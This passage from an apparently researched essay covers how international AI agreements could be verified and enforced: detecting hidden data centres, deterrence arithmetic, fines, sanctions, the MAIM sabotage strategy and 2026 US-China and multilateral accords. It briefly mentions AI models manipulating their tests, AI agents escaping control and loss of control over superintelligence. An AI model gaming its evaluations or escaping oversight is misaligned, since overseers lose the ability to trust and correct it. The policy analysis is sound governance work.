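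The pictures exposed a false construction claim and helped to check whether a company was keeping to its permits. They could not show the chips or what the chips were computing. The power estimate was also too rough to verify a declaration. At about 1 kW per H100, an estimate of 200 to 500 MW is consistent with 200,000 to 500,000 chips, so an owner could declare 200,000 and have as many as 500,000.

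Both sites were also public knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists analyst doubts that imagery alone would find an unknown data centre, even a very large one, because the buildings can look like any others. Epoch also searches news reports, permits and company documents, but it warns, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites below 100 MW may escape notice and together hold a lot of compute.

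### Heat and electricity

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and Wasil and colleagues think this heat is difficult to hide. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, which it said showed activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site belonged to a bitcoin-mining company. A thermal image can therefore show that a building is full of busy computers, but not that they are training an AI model.

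Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres, unlike offices, use almost as much power at night as by day, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, the largest of which can draw up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 known data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for a verifier to examine one by one. Above 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000, along with millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power.

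The local utility holds the records, so a foreign verifier needs either the host government's cooperation or a spy. If the host government is running the hidden project, only a spy is of much use.

### Checks on cloud customers

A developer that rents chips has to go through a cloud provider, which could ask who it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that these providers verify their customers' identities and link them to their usage logs. A customer could still try to hide a large training run by splitting it into jobs that each look harmless, as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting threshold.

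Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could catch training runs split into separate jobs by pooling their records. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host frontier training. These companies already keep usage records for billing and track how much data goes in and out. If they reported large jobs to a central body under coded customer names, that body could add up related jobs without seeing anyone's code or data. Providers share little of this information today, and getting the United States, Europe and China to agree on a common body would be harder than building the software.

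American providers could apply such checks well beyond the United States, since they run many of the large data centres abroad. But the checks would not reveal a state that trained a model on its own chips or on those of a provider it controlled.

Seferis and Fist aim only to delay a violator. A typical frontier training run lasts about 100 days, and they assume developers will accept runs of at most 18 months. If the checks forced a violator to take three years or more, they would call the result "effectively safe", because better models would exist by then and the authorities would have had time to react. The first reason doesn't apply under a treaty that halts frontier development, since no better models would be built legally in the meantime and a violator could take three years and still finish first.

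### Insiders and spies

A hidden project needs engineers, technicians and people to buy the equipment, and any of them might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reviews 28 ways to verify compliance with a ban on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. Scher's example to follow is the scheme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator. The SEC gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues report that three people shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

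Fines fund that scheme, but a secret state project might never pay any, so governments would probably have to fund the rewards. Informants would also risk prison, and their families could suffer, so Scher suggests anonymous channels and asylum for the whole family. Since a government might stop its staff from contacting anyone, Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, though this works only for people the inspectors already know about.

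Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each staff member independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 39% chance of exposure that year and one with 50 people has a 5% chance. A government can lower both figures by picking staff for loyalty.

Intelligence services can look for the same people from outside, by intercepting messages, following money and noticing when well-known researchers stop publishing. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and banned interference with the other side's. An AI agreement could do the same. But intelligence services missed most of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than weapons programmes were, because only the chips and data centres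 leave much of a physical trace.

Research on new methods may leave hardly any trace. Scher cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips per method. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes their project easier to notice.

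### Inspecting a suspected site

None of these clues proves a violation, so inspectors have to visit the suspected sites. Scher suggests search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has helped to appoint, and short-notice inspections like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Such inspections are good for confirming a suspicion, but inspectors must first know which building to visit. If a government refused entry, other governments would at least have a reason to investigate further.

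At declared sites, inspectors can also compare the building with its plans. Baker and colleagues propose this check, borrowed from nuclear inspections, to make sure that a data centre has no hidden room containing undeclared chips.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) finds that training dispersed over many small sites would cost more but is feasible, so a registry cannot rely on site size alone. MIRI has therefore widened its definition of the clusters that owners must register, so that it includes those with large amounts of chip memory as well as those with high processing speed. It estimates that the change nearly doubles a violator's costs and forces the violator to use five times as many sites.

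MIRI also relies on collecting existing chips early, on whistleblowers among the many technicians an undeclared project would need, and on inspections that the United States and China could carry out at random or on suspicion. MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that all of these would fail, but it was defending its own treaty and had not yet published the full study behind these estimates. The inspections would also be much weaker if either country could veto them, as the treaty's original draft seems to allow.

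### The odds of finding a project in time

Several weak sources can add up to a fairly good chance of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images have a 20% chance of exposing a hidden project in a year, financial records 15%, and whistleblowers 25%. If the sources work independently, the chance that all three miss the project is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 51%, so the chance of finding it is 49%. Over two years the chance of missing it falls to 0.51^2, or 26%, and the chance of finding it rises to 74%.

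In practice, a project that hides well from one source will often hide well from the others. A government that chooses its staff carefully is likely to be careful about its purchases too. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, and the three sources have yearly chances of 35%, 25% and 45% of exposing them. The other half are careful, and each source has only a 5% chance. The averages are still 20%, 15% and 25%, but the chance that at least one source exposes a project is lower than if the sources were independent.

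| Time available for the search | Chance of detection if the sources are independent | Chance if half the projects are careful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 17% | 17% |
| 1 year | 49% | 44% |
| 2 years | 74% | 60% |
| 3 years | 87% | 68% |

After two years, about nine in ten of the projects still hidden are careful ones, so another year of the same searching finds few of them. A new kind of source that could detect careful projects would help more.

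The odds of detection also depend heavily on whether the violator has to build a data centre. That usually takes 18 to 30 months from plan to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a training run adds another 100 days. With these numbers, a violator who starts from nothing is more likely than not to be found before finishing. One who already has a working site full of unregistered chips needs only the 100 days and has an 83% chance of escaping notice.

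Governments then need time to confirm the discovery and respond. If that takes 100 days, they cannot stop a 100-day run even if they notice it on the second day. Daley calls discovery "information, not a warning" if it comes after someone has trained and copied the model.

Little published evidence is available to replace these invented percentages with real ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all their methods. The AI Futures Project has published an estimate as part of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. That is far more than the 15% Epoch has matched to buildings, but the governments would have Nvidia's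 and TSMC's sales records. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the forecasters call their modelling of covert projects a best guess and say their own team disagreed about it.

Even if they are right, 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one defector with all of them could perform 10^26 operations in ten days. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects that both governments were monitoring. Falling behind would stop the defector from gaining a lasting lead, but not from training a model that was already dangerous at today's level.

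## What can be done to a violator

Discovering a forbidden training run does not by itself stop it. Inspectors caught North Korea cheating fourteen years before its first nuclear test, and it built the bomb anyway. Better inspections alone will not make a violator comply if it expects no response to being caught.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a breach is worth G to a violator that gets away with it. If others catch and punish the violator, it loses that gain and also suffers a penalty S. If the chance of this is p, the breach is worth (1 − p)G − pS on average, so it no longer pays when

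p > G / (G + S).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, p, the probability that a violator is both caught and punished, must be above 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, to deter violations. Governments that punish only half the violators they catch must therefore catch more than 40% of all violators. If they punish one in five or fewer of those they catch, even catching every violator would not deter violations.

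The formula assumes that punishment takes away the gain. If a company pays a fine but keeps its model and customers, it keeps the gain, and p must be above G/S to deter it, or 25% in the example. Taking away the gain matters more when the gain is large. If the gain and the penalty are both 40, a chance of punishment just above 50% deters a violator that would lose the gain, but even certain punishment would only cancel out the gain for a violator that keeps it. An order to withdraw or delete a model can therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

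Punishment can deter even if it comes late. With the illustrative odds used above for hidden projects, searchers have a 17% chance of finding a project within 100 days, the length of a training run, but a 68% chance within three years. They would usually be too late to stop the run, but a 68% chance of being caught is well above the 40% needed to deter it.

This no longer works if the prize is a decisive lead.

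| Gain from the breach | Penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 360 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

A decisive lead both raises the gain from a violation (G) and lowers the penalty (S), because a state that can overpower its rivals need not fear their sanctions. Punishment after the project succeeds is then useless, so rivals have to stop it before that point. If a government would breach only because it fears its rival is cheating, reassurance lowers G, which may be easier than raising S.

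Penalizing innocent parties after false alarms weakens deterrence because it reduces what a party gains by complying. A group that wants to cause a pandemic isn't weighing profits against penalties, so the only useful measures against it are those that make an attack harder.

### Fines, licences and personal liability

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is about eleven days of sales and comparable to the cost of a frontier model.

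Whether that deters depends on the breach. Suppose such a company could launch a model a month early by skipping its tests, and earn an extra €300 million. If it expected to keep that money, the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of being fined that much was above 50%. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may worry a company with many European customers more than the fine does. But the company could still sell the model elsewhere.

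California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. The penalty may still be enough to secure compliance with most of the law's requirements, since publishing a safety framework costs a large developer little. But it is far too small to deter a company that stands to earn hundreds of millions by concealing a dangerous incident, unless it expects many separate penalties or serious damage to its reputation.

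Neither law appears to have led to a fine by the start of December 2026. In Europe that is unsurprising after four months, since the Commission took two years from opening proceedings to fine the social network X €120 million under a different digital law in December 2025. In California, the attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. Companies therefore have to guess how often regulators will punish the breaches they find, and even an estimate of half the time could be too high.

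Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should raise the chance of detection without changing the penalty. How much this helps depends on the size of the fine. If audits raised a violator's chance of punishment from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of a breach would rise by $400,000 if the penalty were $1 million, and by €240 million if it were €600 million. An auditor that depends on the developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

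Requiring a licence to train or sell large models would give regulators a stronger threat, because they could halt a developer's business by suspending its licence. American regulators used a similar power in 2019, when they grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. The grounding lasted twenty months and cost Boeing around $20 billion, while the criminal fine it agreed to in 2021 was $244 million. Neither the EU nor California requires a licence to train a model. Regulators may also hesitate to suspend a company that matters to the national economy, and the Americans grounded the plane only after most other countries had done so. A government could also abuse this power to punish a critic or protect a favourite.

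Lawmakers could also punish executives personally. Shareholders pay a company's fine, so a chief executive whose bonus depends on an early launch may gain from a breach that costs the company money. American accounting law makes executives certify the accounts, with up to twenty years in prison for those who wilfully certify false ones. SB 53 has no equivalent for safety reports. A prison term frightens a billionaire more than a fine does, but prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, and a badly drafted law could make staff stop writing down their worries.

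### Chips, sanctions and trade

No court can collect a fine from a state that breaks an agreement, so other states have to withhold something it needs. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had already paid heavy fines. Without American parts, it stopped its main operations within a month. Trump and Xi then worked out a way to save it, and in July the department lifted the ban in return for another $1 billion fine and $400 million held as security.

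The suppliers of AI chips could make a similar threat, and cloud companies could cut off a violator's rented servers the same day. ZTE's rescue also shows that governments may not carry out such a threat, because jobs and trade talks can matter more to them than a breach. Cutting off supplies works best before a violator has what it needs. A state that already has 100,000 chips can keep training on them for years, though it will struggle to replace chips that fail or to keep up with newer ones.

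Wider economic sanctions have a mixed record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of the cases since 1914 at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the cases in an earlier edition and accepted only about 5% as successes, because he thought force or other causes explained most of the other claimed successes. Both counts probably understate deterrence, because sanctions aren't imposed when the threat of them works. But lost trade seldom makes a state give up something it considers vital to its security, and governments increasingly see AI that way.

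Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the aim of an AI agreement in nearly the same terms as the formula. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable and the penalties heavy enough that compliance is the rational choice. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering through pressure rather than a treaty. Its members review one another's laws, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps, which banks everywhere then treat as riskier. A 2021 IMF working paper estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a listing. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on the list and tightened its rules to get off it. A similar list of countries that fail to monitor their data centres could influence chip sellers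 and investors. It would be most useful against countries that host other people's chips and would have little effect on the United States or China.

Trade measures can also pressure states that never joined an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, forbids its members to trade in those chemicals with non-members. Each new member left outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers, which made staying out more costly. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

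The protocol has also survived a serious breach. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported that somebody was again producing CFC-11, a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and emissions fell back within about two years. AI regulation would lack two advantages of the ozone treaty. The banned gas drifts to measuring stations in other countries. Substitutes were also available, so violators saved only a little money and the Chinese government had no reason to defend them.

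The economist William Nordhaus proposed a general version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Non-membership is public, so p is close to 1, and a country is better off joining once the tariff costs it more than the obligations would. In Nordhaus's model of fifteen regions, voluntary agreements without a tariff achieve almost nothing. Tariffs of a few per cent are enough to sustain a broad club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but even a 10% tariff cannot sustain one at $100.

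The same limit would apply to an AI club. If members only had to register chips and report accidents, many countries would join to keep buying chips and cloud services. If they had to give up frontier training, a country with a good chance of leading the field would probably accept the tariff instead. China would also retaliate. When Beijing tightened its controls on rare-earth exports in October 2025 and Trump threatened a 100% tariff, the two governments agreed to a truce within weeks because each could badly hurt the other. A club would therefore be better at keeping dozens of smaller countries from hosting a defector than at forcing one of the two leading powers to join.

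### Threatening sabotage

If a decisive lead is at stake, rivals may try to stop a project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this threat already restrains the major powers, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

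They reason that a state about to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, and that a rival expecting either outcome would rather wreck the project than wait. Since each side knows this, they argue, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, returned to the danger of losing control in November 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

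The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities and keep projects visible enough that no state attacks out of mistaken fear.

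MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes the project, on evidence that may be wrong. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when there is little doubt that one has occurred. The MAIM threat mainly lowers the chance that a breach will bring any gain, so it could work even against a state that no later penalty could hurt, but only if other states find the project in time.

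Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, disputes this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that spies may watch chips and power but miss a breakthrough that comes from a better method, as when DeepSeek surprised much of the American industry, and that closer spying may look like preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a serious bid for superintelligence would involve huge data centres and many employees, and that AI companies are bad at keeping secrets. This is a good answer for today's largest projects, but it will become weaker if the compute required keeps falling or if governments move the work into guarded military sites.

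Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also question whether one attack could decisively stop a project. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a strike on the data centre may not destroy much of the work. A state with only one suitable data centre might need two years to replace it, but a state with several could continue elsewhere almost at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Defenders of MAIM can answer that an attacker can strike repeatedly, and that a state facing years of sabotage may prefer a deal. Repeated strikes require the attacker to keep finding new weaknesses while the victim repairs the old ones.

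It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a single event, but AI takes over the work of AI research gradually. A state may cross a vague red line without realising it, or stop just short of a precise one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the natural danger point is research that runs without human involvement. They argue that deterrence has always tolerated some vagueness, and that talks can reduce it. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is warier of talking openly about force. When Shapira asked whether the United States should get bombs ready in case data centres went rogue, Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said". Staying silent is less provocative than making a public threat, but a rival then has to guess where the line is.

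Escalation is the gravest danger. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and even a cyberattack could lead to war if it spread to hospitals or the power grid. A mistaken report could also trigger escalation. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger already exists, because a frightened nuclear power might attack whether or not anyone had named the strategy, and that an understood series of steps is safer than improvisation. This is a reason to prepare for such a crisis, but the crisis might still not end peacefully.

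The threat of attack is most believable against weak states. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. Between equals, Washington would have to accept that China might sabotage American companies on the same grounds, and no administration has said it would accept this. Military threats also discourage openness, as Iran's conduct since the 2025 strikes suggests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows members to go beyond trade restrictions and use sabotage or military action against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. Inspections under such a treaty could at least make an attack less likely to be based on a mistake.

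### What governments have agreed so far

Between September and November 2026, governments and companies announced several arrangements for frontier AI. None of them contains a penalty.

| Arrangement | Who accepted it | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September | Trump and the heads of six American companies | Outside auditors, none of them appointed by the government | None |
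| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | None | None |
| Shenzhen understandings, November | Trump and Xi | None announced | None announced |
| Call for Control, September | At launch, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Asks states to explore an institution that could enable it | None |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups | Promises independent evaluation | None announced |

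The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and appoint a committee of independent directors to ensure that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set a common testing method, so a company could choose an undemanding auditor and an easy test.

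In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, points out that nobody can break the accord's promise on controls, because it says only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt them. The only firm "will" he finds is in a promise to meet regularly about standards. By contrast, the law requires CFIUS's own agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and in 2024 the committee fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking one.

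The official is right that the accord creates no penalty, but its wording is slightly firmer than he suggests. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in the partisan Western Journal that quotes the accord at length, reports that the companies say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A company that says so publicly and then skips its audits might face a claim that it deceived its customers, which is part of California's case against OpenAI. The accord also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Until they become law, a company that ignores them risks mainly embarrassment and Trump's displeasure, which may matter a lot to companies that want federal contracts.

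Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first American agreement with China on frontier AI that autumn. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks classes both as confidence-building measures, which reduce the danger of misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to abandon, and Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under one in 2023.

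The channel could still help contain the kind of crisis MAIM might cause. A government whose training run had failed could ask whether its rival was responsible, and a government whose AI agents had escaped could say that it was not attacking anyone. But The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the two sides have not defined an AI incident, so neither knows when it must call the other. The channel also does not penalise a government that stays silent.

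Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has said what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

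On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contained this. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article reports that Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, so the new understanding extends that one to a wider range of operations.

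TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with inspectors, since an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends is technically involved in the decision. The understanding also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not prevent either country from training a more dangerous model. Shenzhen therefore added a stated intention and an unwritten principle to the September arrangements, and a violator has little reason to fear either.

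Other governments have asked for more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 supporting countries. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) stresses that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

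The signatories have more leverage than they used in the text. Of the six states that an agreement most needs, only the Netherlands signed at launch, but it can control exports of ASML's machines. The European Commission represents one of the largest markets for AI services. If the signatories made access to those machines or customers depend on inspections, they would begin to form a club in Nordhaus's sense. They would also risk a dispute with the United States, whose companies would be the first to face the conditions.

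France took a similar approach on 9 November with a text that companies could also sign. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down, while governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the ten companies that signed, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Clearer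 liability could eventually provide a penalty if the governments that promised it pass the necessary laws.

Under the guardrails Wagman suggests, the American and Chinese governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI taking over a fast-growing share of AI research or models getting better at manipulating their tests. When the signs appeared, both would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached a dangerous capability. The simplest penalty for breaking this promise is that the other side stops keeping its own, which needs no court or international body. But each government would need to be able to tell whether the other had slowed down, and Harris told Shapira that the technology to check this confidently does not yet exist.
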